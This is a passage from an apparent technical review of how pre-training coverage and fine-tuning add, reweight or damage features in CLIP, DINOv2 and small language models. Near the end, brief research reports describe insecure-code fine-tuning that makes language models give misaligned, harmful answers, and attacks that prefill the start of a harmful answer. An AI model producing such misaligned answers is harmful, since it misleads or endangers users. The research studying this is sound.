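A variety of styles helped even when none of them was the test style, but adding sketches of other classes didn't. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to treat any sketch as one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training, so they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The replacement sketches came from a different dataset, which may have contributed, but the result suggests that partial coverage can itself create a spurious feature.

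Even with varied training data, models did not reach good accuracy on Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles, if the data contained no doodles of the test classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the models' intermediate features for doodles had little in common with those for other styles.

Retraining the original CLIP without a given style would be very expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make it forget some styles instead. They trained it to encode images from DomainNet, a collection in six styles, so that they were indistinguishable from random noise, while it continued to learn from ordinary captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches dropped from 57.9% to 45.5%, whereas training on the captioned images alone left it at 57.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet also dropped, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure removed more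 than the intended styles and only roughly imitates a gap in coverage.

### The alignment hypothesis

These studies vary what a model sees in pre-training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, argue that what matters is how well the model has learned it. They measure this with an alignment score for each test image $x$:

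$$A(x)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|}$$

Here $f_I$ is CLIP's image network, $f_T$ is its text network, and $t$ is a phrase that names the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and text embeddings, and a high value means CLIP already matches the image to its label. Teterwak and colleagues compute the score before fine-tuning, and their alignment hypothesis is that it predicts whether the model will classify the image correctly after fine-tuning on other environments.

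They compared this with the similarity of each test image to its nearest neighbor in LAION-400M. Similarity was a weak predictor. When they split five benchmarks into more and less similar images, accuracy differed by only about 6 points on average. Some test images even had exact duplicates in the pre-training data. One likely reason is that CLIP learns from captions, and the caption of a similar image may have nothing to do with the class in the test. A picture of a dog with the caption "best birthday ever" teaches CLIP little about the word "dog". Consistent with this, similarity to the fine-tuning images, which are labeled by class, predicted accuracy well on Office-Home.

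Son and colleagues found something similar after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on 33 other datasets. Accuracy on a dataset had almost no correlation with how different its images looked from ImageNet's (−0.10), but a much stronger one with how different its classes were (−0.61). Averaging the two measures gave the strongest correlation (−0.76).

Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment score to split the five benchmarks, which all belong to DomainBed. They first checked samples of images by eye and found that many of those with very low scores had the wrong label, so they discarded everything below 0.15. They also discarded images above 0.4, since these often contained the name of the class in writing. They put the dividing line between poorly and well-aligned images at 0.21. They then fine-tuned CLIP on all but one environment of each benchmark, without splitting the training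 data, and tested it on the remaining one:

| | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, an OOD objective that matches the features' variances and correlations across environments, did slightly worse than ERM. The more successful methods all limit how much fine-tuning can change the network. MIRO keeps its features close to the original ones, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. CLIPood is the best single method, but it scores 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images. A combination of two older methods does equally well on those images.

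Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pre-trained features and mostly fail to learn new ones that generalize. A ResNet-50 they trained from random weights on the same benchmarks averaged 28.0% over all images, while a CLIP model fine-tuned with the same method reached 73.6%. The two networks have different designs, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that most of the useful features come from pre-training.

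### Are poorly aligned images missing features, or just hard?

The poorly aligned images are harder for every model. Even the model that also trained on the test environment scored 15 points lower on them, which accounts for more than half of CLIPood's 27.6-point drop. Teterwak and colleagues also placed the dividing line where accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise clearly, which helps make the gap large.

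In many of the poorly aligned images, the labeled object is only a small part of the scene. Some of the "cars" are in pictures of historic buildings, and some of the "beds" are in pictures of entire children's rooms. Objects were smaller in the poorly aligned images than in the rest on every benchmark except TerraIncognita, which consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, also had trouble with the poorly aligned images, scoring 58.9% on that part of Office-Home and 87.4% on the rest. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that this is because both models learned from similar web data, but it could also be because the images are simply difficult.

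Wrong labels are a smaller problem. The benchmark kept images that scored between 0.15 and 0.20, and among these the researchers judged 23% of the labels wrong in TerraIncognita, 12% in Office-Home, 11% in DomainNet, 3% in VLCS and none in PACS. But such errors also lower the score of the model trained on the test environment, so they probably don't explain much of its lead over CLIPood.

That lead varies a great deal between benchmarks. These are the scores on poorly aligned images:

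| | CLIP without fine-tuning | CLIPood | Fine-tuning that includes the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 48.1% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
| PACS | 81.4% | 87.2% | 92.9% |
| VLCS | 80.2% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| DomainNet | 26.3% | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 4.5% | 19.9% | 83.2% |

The average lead is 18.7 points, but only 7.6 without TerraIncognita, and CLIPood is ahead on Office-Home. TerraIncognita may also exaggerate the problem. Automatic cameras often take several pictures of the same animal, so a model trained on some of a camera's pictures may have already seen near-duplicates of the test pictures.

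Fine-tuning can also help with images that CLIP aligns poorly. CLIPood gained 9.0 points over the original CLIP model on poorly aligned images and 5.7 on well-aligned ones. Without TerraIncognita, the gains were 7.4 and 0.5. On PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of the original model's 160 mistakes on poorly aligned images and introduced 15 new ones. On well-aligned images, it corrected 70 of 211 mistakes but introduced 179, so fine-tuning lowered accuracy there.

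These gains don't show that fine-tuning created new features. The alignment score compares an image with one particular phrase, so it measures how well the zero-shot classifier works rather than everything the image network has learned. Most of the poorly aligned images in PACS and VLCS show people. CLIP probably has features for recognizing people, but "a photo of a person" describes those pictures poorly, perhaps because web captions tend to say what people are doing or who they are. Fine-tuning could correct such mistakes by changing how the model uses features it already has. A linear probe trained on the pre-trained features, with labels from the test environment, could check whether the needed features were already there.

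Newer methods are hard to judge in this respect when their papers report only overall accuracy. On the same five benchmarks, *SHED* (2026) reports an average improvement of 9.2% over CLIP without fine-tuning. Its results combine all the images in each benchmark, so the gain could come mainly from images that CLIP already matched well to their labels.

### Broad pre-training doesn't fix a biased fine-tuning set

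A network can fail out of distribution because the new data contain something its training data lacked, or because it learned to rely on a spurious feature of its training data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pre-training helps with the first problem but not the second.

Their theory concerns logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier with weights $w$. Suppose that every photograph in the fine-tuning set shows a scene in daylight, so a feature that detects darkness is always zero. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, which means that the weight on darkness never changes. In general, if the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to

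$$\hat{w}=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the initial weights, $w_{\text{init}}$, that is perpendicular to everything in those data. Pre-training sets these weights, so it can affect how the classifier handles night scenes. But suppose 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Both settings occur with both animals, so the fine-tuning data alone determine how much weight the classifier gives the setting.

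The theorem takes the features as given and assumes that training runs until it converges. Pre-training a deep network changes the features themselves, so the theorem can't settle what happens there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on modified versions of ImageNet. When they tinted the training images so that the tint predicted the class, and then broke that link in the test, pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness. When a random tint appeared only in the test, they had a good deal. The same was true of real shifts. Among 55 pre-trained models that other developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, some were much more robust than usual on sketches, but none had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, which looks much like ImageNet. (The CLIP model that did well on ImageNet-V2 in Fang and colleagues' study had not been fine-tuned.)

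If the two problems are separate, combining their remedies should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, with test images from later years and some regions rare in the training data. Pre-training and last-layer retraining on balanced data each improved accuracy in the worst region, and they corrected errors on mostly different images. Together, they corrected most of the errors that either had corrected alone. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, where ImageNet supplied most of the useful features but the network still needed balanced data to use them well.

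Good pre-training can also make it practical to replace the biased data. For the hair-color task in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature, Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of just 64 pictures, half of them photographs of women from CelebA and half copies with the hair changed to the other color. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these pictures was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The set contained no men, but the pre-trained model performed better on men than a model trained from scratch on the same kind of data. Models trained from scratch also needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

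### Coverage in language models

Because a large language model's pre-training data is difficult to control, *Facts in Stats* uses small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and artificial text. The text contains 100 "facts", each a pair of symbols in which the first determines the second, as a country determines its capital. The facts appear in ten templates, which differ in the pattern of the surrounding symbols, in the positions where the fact goes, or in both. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine, then tested whether the model could complete a fact in a template where that fact had never appeared. Each fact and each template occurred about equally often in every setting, so only the coverage of fact-template combinations changed.

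All the models learned to complete facts perfectly in familiar templates. But when each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, recall failed badly in new ones if the fact's positions varied, and longer training didn't fix this. If the fact always occupied the same positions, low template diversity caused only a slight delay. High diversity also slowed learning. After 3,000 training steps, a medium level of diversity gave the best recall in new templates, but by 16,000 steps the models with high diversity had caught up.

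The researchers then examined the features by retraining the last layer from scratch:

| Pre-training | Later training | Result in new templates |
|---|---|---|
| One template per fact | Last layer only, nine templates per fact | Barely better than before |
| Nine templates per fact | Last layer only, one template per fact | Perfect |
| Nine templates per fact | Whole network, one template per fact | Performance declines |

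Retraining the last layer couldn't make up for narrow pre-training. After diverse pre-training, the features were good enough that retraining the last layer on narrow data still produced the right classifier, but training the whole network on that data damaged the features.

Weights that work in every template also fit the narrow data perfectly, but training on narrow data doesn't find them. When the researchers copied the first layer (which turns symbols into lists of numbers) from a model trained on diverse data and froze it, the rest of the network learned the templates' patterns and positions well from narrow data. Recalling facts in new templates improved only when they copied the last layer too. These models have only four layers and represent each symbol with 32 numbers, so the exact levels of diversity they need may not carry over to large language models.

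Coverage matters in fine-tuning data too. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared ways to choose a subset of a dataset for fine-tuning two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Picking examples at random covered the full dataset better than picking them by difficulty, and worked as well or better.

Robot tasks offer a similar test because they can combine familiar steps in new ways. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), models with better pre-training coverage generally did better on new combinations after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set had one demonstration for each of 64 tasks. Fine-tuning greatly improved the models whose pre-training had covered few combinations, but it could make the model with the best coverage worse, even on familiar tasks. The researchers suspect this model overfitted to the 64 demonstrations.

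## Does fine-tuning add features, reweight them or damage them?

Fine-tuning updates every layer, so its gains on the images that CLIP aligned poorly could have come from new features or from better use of old ones. One argument that it mostly reweights existing features is that the weights change so little. Good evidence also shows that it can damage useful features. The strongest evidence that it creates new ones is theoretical, because the tools for looking inside a model can't yet distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model uses differently.

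### The tangent-kernel argument

Let $w_0$ be a network's pre-trained weights and $w$ its weights after fine-tuning. If the two are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\sum_j (w_j-w_{0,j})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}(x;w_0)$$

Each derivative measures how much the output for input $x$ would change if weight $j$ changed slightly. The derivatives depend only on the input and the pre-trained weights, so they act as a fixed set of features, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) features. Fine-tuning only sets how much of each feature to add. Yang and colleagues use this expansion to extend their counterexample from last-layer retraining to fine-tuning.

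Even so, fine-tuning can use far more information than last-layer retraining. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 final features but about 23.5 million weights below its last layer, each with its own derivative. These derivatives carry information from every layer, so a small change in the weights could restore a feature that the later layers had discarded, like those Uselis and Oh found. The feature would be new to the final representation, although the network was already computing it.

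A single ReLU unit illustrates what small changes can't do. Suppose its output is $\max(0,\ x_1+\delta x_2)$ and pre-training has left $\delta$ at zero. According to the expansion, raising $\delta$ makes the output depend on $x_2$ only where $x_1$ is positive and the unit is already active. Raising $\delta$ actually also changes which inputs activate the unit. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, a $\delta$ of 0.1 switches the unit on or off for only 3% of inputs, so the expansion is a good approximation, but a $\delta$ of 1 does so for 25%. If $\delta$ grows much larger, the unit becomes a detector for $x_2$, which no combination of the original derivatives could produce.

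The argument therefore fails when the weights move far. This is more likely when there is a lot of fine-tuning data to fit, or when the learning rate is large, since a single step can then change the derivatives considerably. Theorists call training "lazy" if the derivatives stay nearly fixed and "rich" if they change. *Get rich quick* (2024) explains that which of these happens depends partly on the size of the starting weights and on how that size differs between layers.

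### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how fine-tuning can damage good features. In their model the output is $v^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ is a linear feature extractor and $v$ is the last layer. Pre-training has made $B$ good, but $v$ is new and starts at zero or at random. The gradient for the feature extractor is

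$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their labels. Each update to $B$ is built from training inputs, so the features don't change in any direction that is absent from the training data. But the last layer applies to all inputs. It adjusts to the changed features and is then wrong for the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose the right answer is $x_1+x_2$ and the pre-trained feature is exactly that sum. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. The network only needs to learn $v=1$, where $v$ is the output layer's weight on the feature. If $v$ starts at 0 and both layers train at the same rate, $v$ and the feature's weight on $x_1$ rise together until their product is 1. Training ends with $v=0.79$ and the feature $1.27x_1+x_2$. The network fits the training data perfectly, but its response to $x_2$ is 0.79 instead of 1.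 If $v$ starts at 2, the response to $x_2$ ends up at 1.82. Refitting $v$ afterwards can't fully repair this, because the feature no longer gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weight. Linear probing trains only $v$, so it finds $v=1$ and gives the right answer for all inputs.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the pre-trained features are good enough, the OOD error stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The bound grows with the distance between the starting last layer and the ideal one, which suggests fitting the last layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, $v$ would start at 1 and nothing would need to change. The proof that this two-step method works covers only perfect pre-trained features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

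They tested all three approaches on deep networks with six training sets and ten OOD test sets. These are the average accuracies:

| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than linear probing in distribution and 7 points lower out of distribution. Most of the out-of-distribution loss came from DomainNet (24 points) and two unusual variants of ImageNet (18 points each). On the other seven test sets, the average loss was about 1 point. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two test sets that closely replicate the training data, including CIFAR-10.1, where it scored 92.3% against 82.7%. Unusually, fine-tuning also did worse in distribution on DomainNet, possibly because the training set had only about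 20,000 images.

Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by OOD test accuracy, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17, a set of animal photographs. As predicted, features moved further for images like the training data than for OOD images, but only about 13% further. In the linear theory, features in unseen directions wouldn't move at all. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning reduced the movement to less than a tenth of its original size for both kinds of image.

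### Fine-tuning and robustness since then

Plain fine-tuning still makes CLIP less robust in recent tests. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports these accuracies after fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% |

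Like CLIPood, WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. It recovers most of what fine-tuning lost on renditions while keeping the gain on ImageNet. Several baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also keep the model close to its pre-trained state in some way. Fitting the last layer first is still in use, as the first of three phases in *FACT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning with a small number of selected examples.

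Fine-tuning doesn't always trade robustness for accuracy, however. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of adapting a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million labeled ImageNet images. When the model was fine-tuned on one DomainNet style and tested on the others, its robustness to those other styles closely tracked its accuracy. This may be compatible with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can beat linear probing out of distribution when the pre-trained features are weaker. A network that learned mostly from photographs may lack good features for sketches and clip art, so fine-tuning has more room to improve its features and fewer good ones to damage.

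### Detectors of AI-written text

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) studies the detection of AI-written text, a task where the most useful feature exists before fine-tuning. Many detectors are language models fine-tuned on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Smirnov took such a model before fine-tuning and computed the difference between its average representations of AI and human text. This difference is a direction that orders texts by how predictable their wording is.

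The important test for a detector is text from AI models that weren't in its training data. Smirnov measures performance on this test by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. A linear probe on the frozen model scored 0.752 and the fully fine-tuned detector scored 0.831, so the frozen features account for about three-quarters of the performance above chance.

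Smirnov then split the fine-tuned detector into the part that follows the original predictability direction and the part that doesn't. On text from unfamiliar AI models, the first part scored 0.72 to 0.86 and the second only 0.55 to 0.60. When the AI and human texts were equally predictable by the detector's own internal measure, the full detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.58. On newspaper articles like those in its training data, it stayed at 0.99. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the detector something besides predictability, but this helped little on text from other AI models.

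The title still overstates the case, since Smirnov concedes that full fine-tuning beats a frozen probe on four of five architectures when both use the same data. Amplifying a single score doesn't change how it ranks texts, so amplification alone can't raise AUROC from 0.752 to 0.831. Fine-tuning must also have changed how the detector combines predictability with other features, or added something that transfers. Smirnov also reports that a frozen probe reached 0.893 with 25 examples per class, but the probe and the fine-tuned model weren't compared on the same data, and the result is fragile when the probe relies on a single model.

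Predictability also causes the detectors' worst mistakes. One rated the median formal essay by a native English speaker as 99.5% likely to be AI-written. Smirnov tried to fix this with IRM, VREx and CORAL. On one architecture, the share of formal essays wrongly flagged fell only from 4.6% to 4.0%. On another, the detector lost most of its ability to recognize text from unfamiliar AI models, and on a third it wrongly flagged far more journalism. These OOD objectives reward features that work across AI models, and predictability is one, so they don't discourage detectors from using it.

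### Domain feature collapse

Fine-tuning can also weaken features because the new task doesn't need them. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. If all the training images are tissue slides, for example, they share the features that mark them as tissue slides, so those features don't help tell the classes apart.

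Their theorem treats training as the minimization of

$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y)$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ the representation and $y$ the label. $I$ is mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes whatever the representation retains about the image, and the second rewards whatever helps to predict the label. Domain features add to the penalty and bring no reward, so the best representation that still predicts the label contains no information about them. The theorem assumes that domain features are independent of class features. It also assumes complete compression, which real training may not achieve.

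The experiments test whether a network can recognize that an image doesn't belong to any class it knows. Yang, Kar and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images it also accepts. They used the same nearest-neighbor method on DINOv2 features before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over ten datasets, the shares wrongly accepted were:

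| | Different kind of image | Same kind, unseen class |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Frozen model as a filter, then fine-tuned model | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made the features better at separating classes but worse at recognizing foreign images. Keeping a frozen copy as a filter avoided most of the damage. The collapse was far from complete, though, because a different detection method using the same fine-tuned features accepted only 18.5% of foreign images. It would have accepted 95% if the features didn't distinguish those images at all. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure mutual information directly. They also tested the detection of unfamiliar images, which doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes a network worse at classifying familiar objects in new settings. *Facts in Stats* gives more direct evidence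 of that kind of damage, since fine-tuning a whole language model on narrow data made it worse at recalling facts in new templates.

### When fine-tuning can learn a new feature

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can add a missing feature without losing the old ones. In their model, the right answer is a sum of ReLU units, each of which responds to one direction in the input:

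$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\ x\cdot w_i^*)$$

The network learned the first $m$ directions exactly during pre-training, but not the last one. It also has a spare unit, whose weights are tiny and point in a random direction. During fine-tuning, the last layer adapts so quickly that its weights are always optimal for the current features.

Under these conditions, each unit's weight vector changes direction but keeps its length. Shorter vectors turn faster, at a speed proportional to one over the length squared. If the known units have length 1 and the spare unit has length 0.01, the same gradient turns the spare unit 10,000 times as fast. The spare unit can therefore turn to the missing direction before the known units turn noticeably.

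The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to one another and that the inputs have many more dimensions than there are features. The number of fine-tuning examples needed is proportional to the number of input dimensions and doesn't depend on how many features pre-training supplied. That many examples would not be enough for a randomly initialized network, so pre-training helps the network learn a feature that pre-training didn't provide.

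Kumar and colleagues' remedy, fitting the last layer once and then fine-tuning, doesn't fully succeed in this setting. While the new feature is missing, the last layer compensates by giving the known features too much weight. With ten known features, ignoring the spare unit, the best weight for each is then 1.08 instead of 1. Boursier and Flammarion avoid this problem because their last layer keeps readjusting as the new feature develops. The remedy is thus better suited to cases where pre-training has already supplied good features.

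The proof assumes a spare unit and nearly ideal pre-training, and it's unclear how closely real networks match these conditions. The network is also tested on the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so the proof shows that fine-tuning can learn a feature that the new data reveal, but not that fine-tuning can find one that matters only in some other environment.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly fine-tuning favors old features over new ones. In their simplified network, each input coordinate is a feature, and its overall weight is the product of a first-layer weight and a last-layer weight. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and training converges to the one with the lowest total penalty. Using a feature adds a smaller penalty if pre-training already gave it a large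 weight.

Suppose both layers start pre-training with weights of about 0.02, and the last layer is reset to zero before fine-tuning. By their formula, the penalty for giving a feature a weight of 1 is then about 13 times as large if pre-training left the feature unused as it is if pre-training had already given it that weight. If the last layer is reset to 2 instead, the penalty for the unused feature is only about 1.5 times as large, but training then tends to spread weight over many features instead of picking out the few that matter.

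Anguita and colleagues find that smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let a network reuse old features and still select among them. This works best when the new task needs a subset of the features from pre-training. In experiments, the same settings also affected ResNets trained on images and transformers trained on arithmetic. But as in Chen and colleagues' model, every feature in the theory is already a separate part of the input, so a "new" feature is one that the network hasn't used before.

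Pre-training can also make features too specialized. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyzes an extreme case in which the features collapse onto a single direction that suits the first task. A refitted last layer can then use only that direction.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to list a model's features before and after fine-tuning and look for additions. Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call each dictionary entry a latent, and many latents respond to a recognizable concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Apart from a constant, it approximates their hidden states as

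$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

where $f_j(x)$ is how active latent $j$ is on text $x$, and the vectors $d_j$ are its directions in the two models. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length of zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) applied this method to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, before and after it learned to chat. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it. The crosscoder's training penalizes the length of every direction, which can shrink a base direction to zero when the base model contains the concept only weakly. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept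 with different latents for each model. Minder and colleagues detected both errors by checking how much each supposedly new latent helped reconstruct the base model's hidden states.

A crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents, instead of penalizing their length, largely avoided these errors. Its chat-only latents respond to things like harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of these latents activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

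To test whether these latents affect behavior, Minder and colleagues selected the 3,176 that looked most specific to the chat model. They added half of these at a time to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed only 6%.

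These latents are good candidates for features that fine-tuning created. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. They also examined only one layer, so the base model might compute the same concept in another layer. The crosscoder also failed to reconstruct parts of the hidden states that, over full responses, mattered at least as much as the parts it captured.

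Newer methods try to isolate the effect of fine-tuning more carefully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one in which researchers take a dictionary trained on the base model and retrain the dictionary in stages. They first change only the data or only the model, and then change both. Latents that appear only when both have changed probably come from fine-tuning. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies this method to language models that have learned to process images. It also cites earlier evidence that most latents survive fine-tuning and only a small fraction change meaningfully.

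Such findings may partly reflect the limits of the tools. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Crosscoders can also show differences that don't exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that apparent differences between models can arise partly from how researchers train the dictionary.

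That survey also describes evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing features. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that strengthening a feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers removed the half of a mixed training set closest to toxic features. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

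If fine-tuning depends on existing features, the same fine-tuning should have different effects on different versions of a model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of OLMo 3, an open language model, saved at different points in pre-training. One copy had seen 4.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and another 4.9 trillion. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier copy scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier copy was also more robust to attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer (53% versus 21%). Fine-tuning on insecure code made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer.

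Wen and colleagues chose the two copies because one had done well and the other badly on simple tests of generalization, so two copies chosen at random would probably differ less. They conjecture that the representations needed for generalization can suddenly break and recover during pre-training, even while performance on standard tasks stays stable. If so, fine-tuning the later copy failed to restore something the model had learned. Probing both copies before fine-tuning could show whether the later one had lost the relevant features or only stopped using them.

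## How can training in rounds keep old features and add new ones?

If later training can't reliably restore missing features, the first phase has to learn more features. Bonsai, from Zhang and colleagues, and FeAT (Feature Augmented Training), from Chen and colleagues, try to do this by training in rounds. Both find the training examples that a network gets wrong, then use the next round to improve on those. They differ mainly in how they keep the features from earlier rounds.

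### Learning from mistakes

ColoredMNIST has 50,000 training images, and color agrees with the label in 85% of them. A network that goes by color therefore gets 42,500 right and 7,500 wrong. If we split the images accordingly, the two groups look very different:

| | Color agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| 42,500 images the network gets right | 100% | 75% |
| 7,500 images the network gets wrong | 0% | 75% |

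Suppose the next round minimizes the loss on whichever group has the higher loss. Color is now useless, because relying on it helps one group but hurts the other. A network that had only color could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 in each group. Shape works equally well in both groups and lowers the loss to 0.56, so the network has to use it. Nobody has to mark color as spurious, unlike in Sagawa and colleagues' version of GroupDRO.

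This also explains why training on mistakes can add features where a penalty can't. A network can satisfy IRMv1's penalty by outputting zero for every image. On a group of misclassified images, that output gives a loss of 0.69, which the network can lower only by learning features that predict those images' labels.

Grouping also counteracts gradient starvation. When color matches the label in 99.5% of images, the gradient for learning shape falls to about 2% of its usual size. If the misclassified 0.5% count as much as all the other images together, color no longer predicts the label in the reweighted data, and the gradient for shape returns to its usual size.

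### Bonsai

Zhang and colleagues first train a network with ERM, stopping when a validation set shows that it is starting to overfit. They split the training data into the examples this network gets right and those it gets wrong. They train a second network, from random weights, to minimize the loss on the worse of the two groups. If there is a third round, they also split the data by the second network's mistakes and train a third network to minimize the loss on the worst of the four groups.

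The final step merges the features of all these networks into one representation. A new feature extractor feeds several linear classifiers, and each classifier is trained to reproduce the predictions of one of the earlier networks, a process called distillation. The loss gives equal total weight to the examples that every network got right and to the remaining examples. The classifiers have to be linear because deep classifiers could learn the features themselves while the extractor simply passed on the raw pixels. The researchers then use the merged features as the starting point for ERM or an OOD objective.

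In theory, there is a simple way to tell whether a round has found something new. Let $C_i(\Phi,w)$ be the average loss on group $i$ of a linear classifier $w$ that uses the features $\Phi$, and compare

$$R_{old}=\min_{w}\max_i C_i(\Phi_{old},w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{new}=\min_{\Phi,w}\max_i C_i(\Phi,w)$$

$R_{new}$ is the lowest worst-group loss that a newly trained network can reach. If it is smaller than the lowest worst-group loss that the old features allow, the new network has useful features that the old set lacked.

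The proof uses a minimax theorem, which applies because the loss is convex in $w$. The theorem implies that on some mixture of the groups, no linear classifier using the old features can get a loss below $R_{old}$. The new network's loss is at most $R_{new}$ on every group, and therefore on that mixture too. By Zhang and Bottou's definition, the new features then contain information that the old ones don't. In the ColoredMNIST example, the mixture is half of each group, $R_{old}$ is 0.69 and $R_{new}$ is 0.56. The practical algorithm doesn't include this test, and the researchers set the number of rounds in advance.

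On ColoredMNIST, Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds of Bonsai, froze the merged features and trained a last layer on them with each of six OOD objectives. All six reached a test accuracy between 68.4% and 70.4%. Compared with the best ERM pre-training, IRMv1, VREx and Fishr gained a point or less, spectral decoupling and CLOvE gained about 5 points, and IGA rose from 50.7% to 70.0%. The comparison somewhat favors ERM, because they chose the number of ERM pre-training epochs by test accuracy. Much of Bonsai's advantage is therefore that it doesn't require finding the right number of pre-training epochs for each objective.

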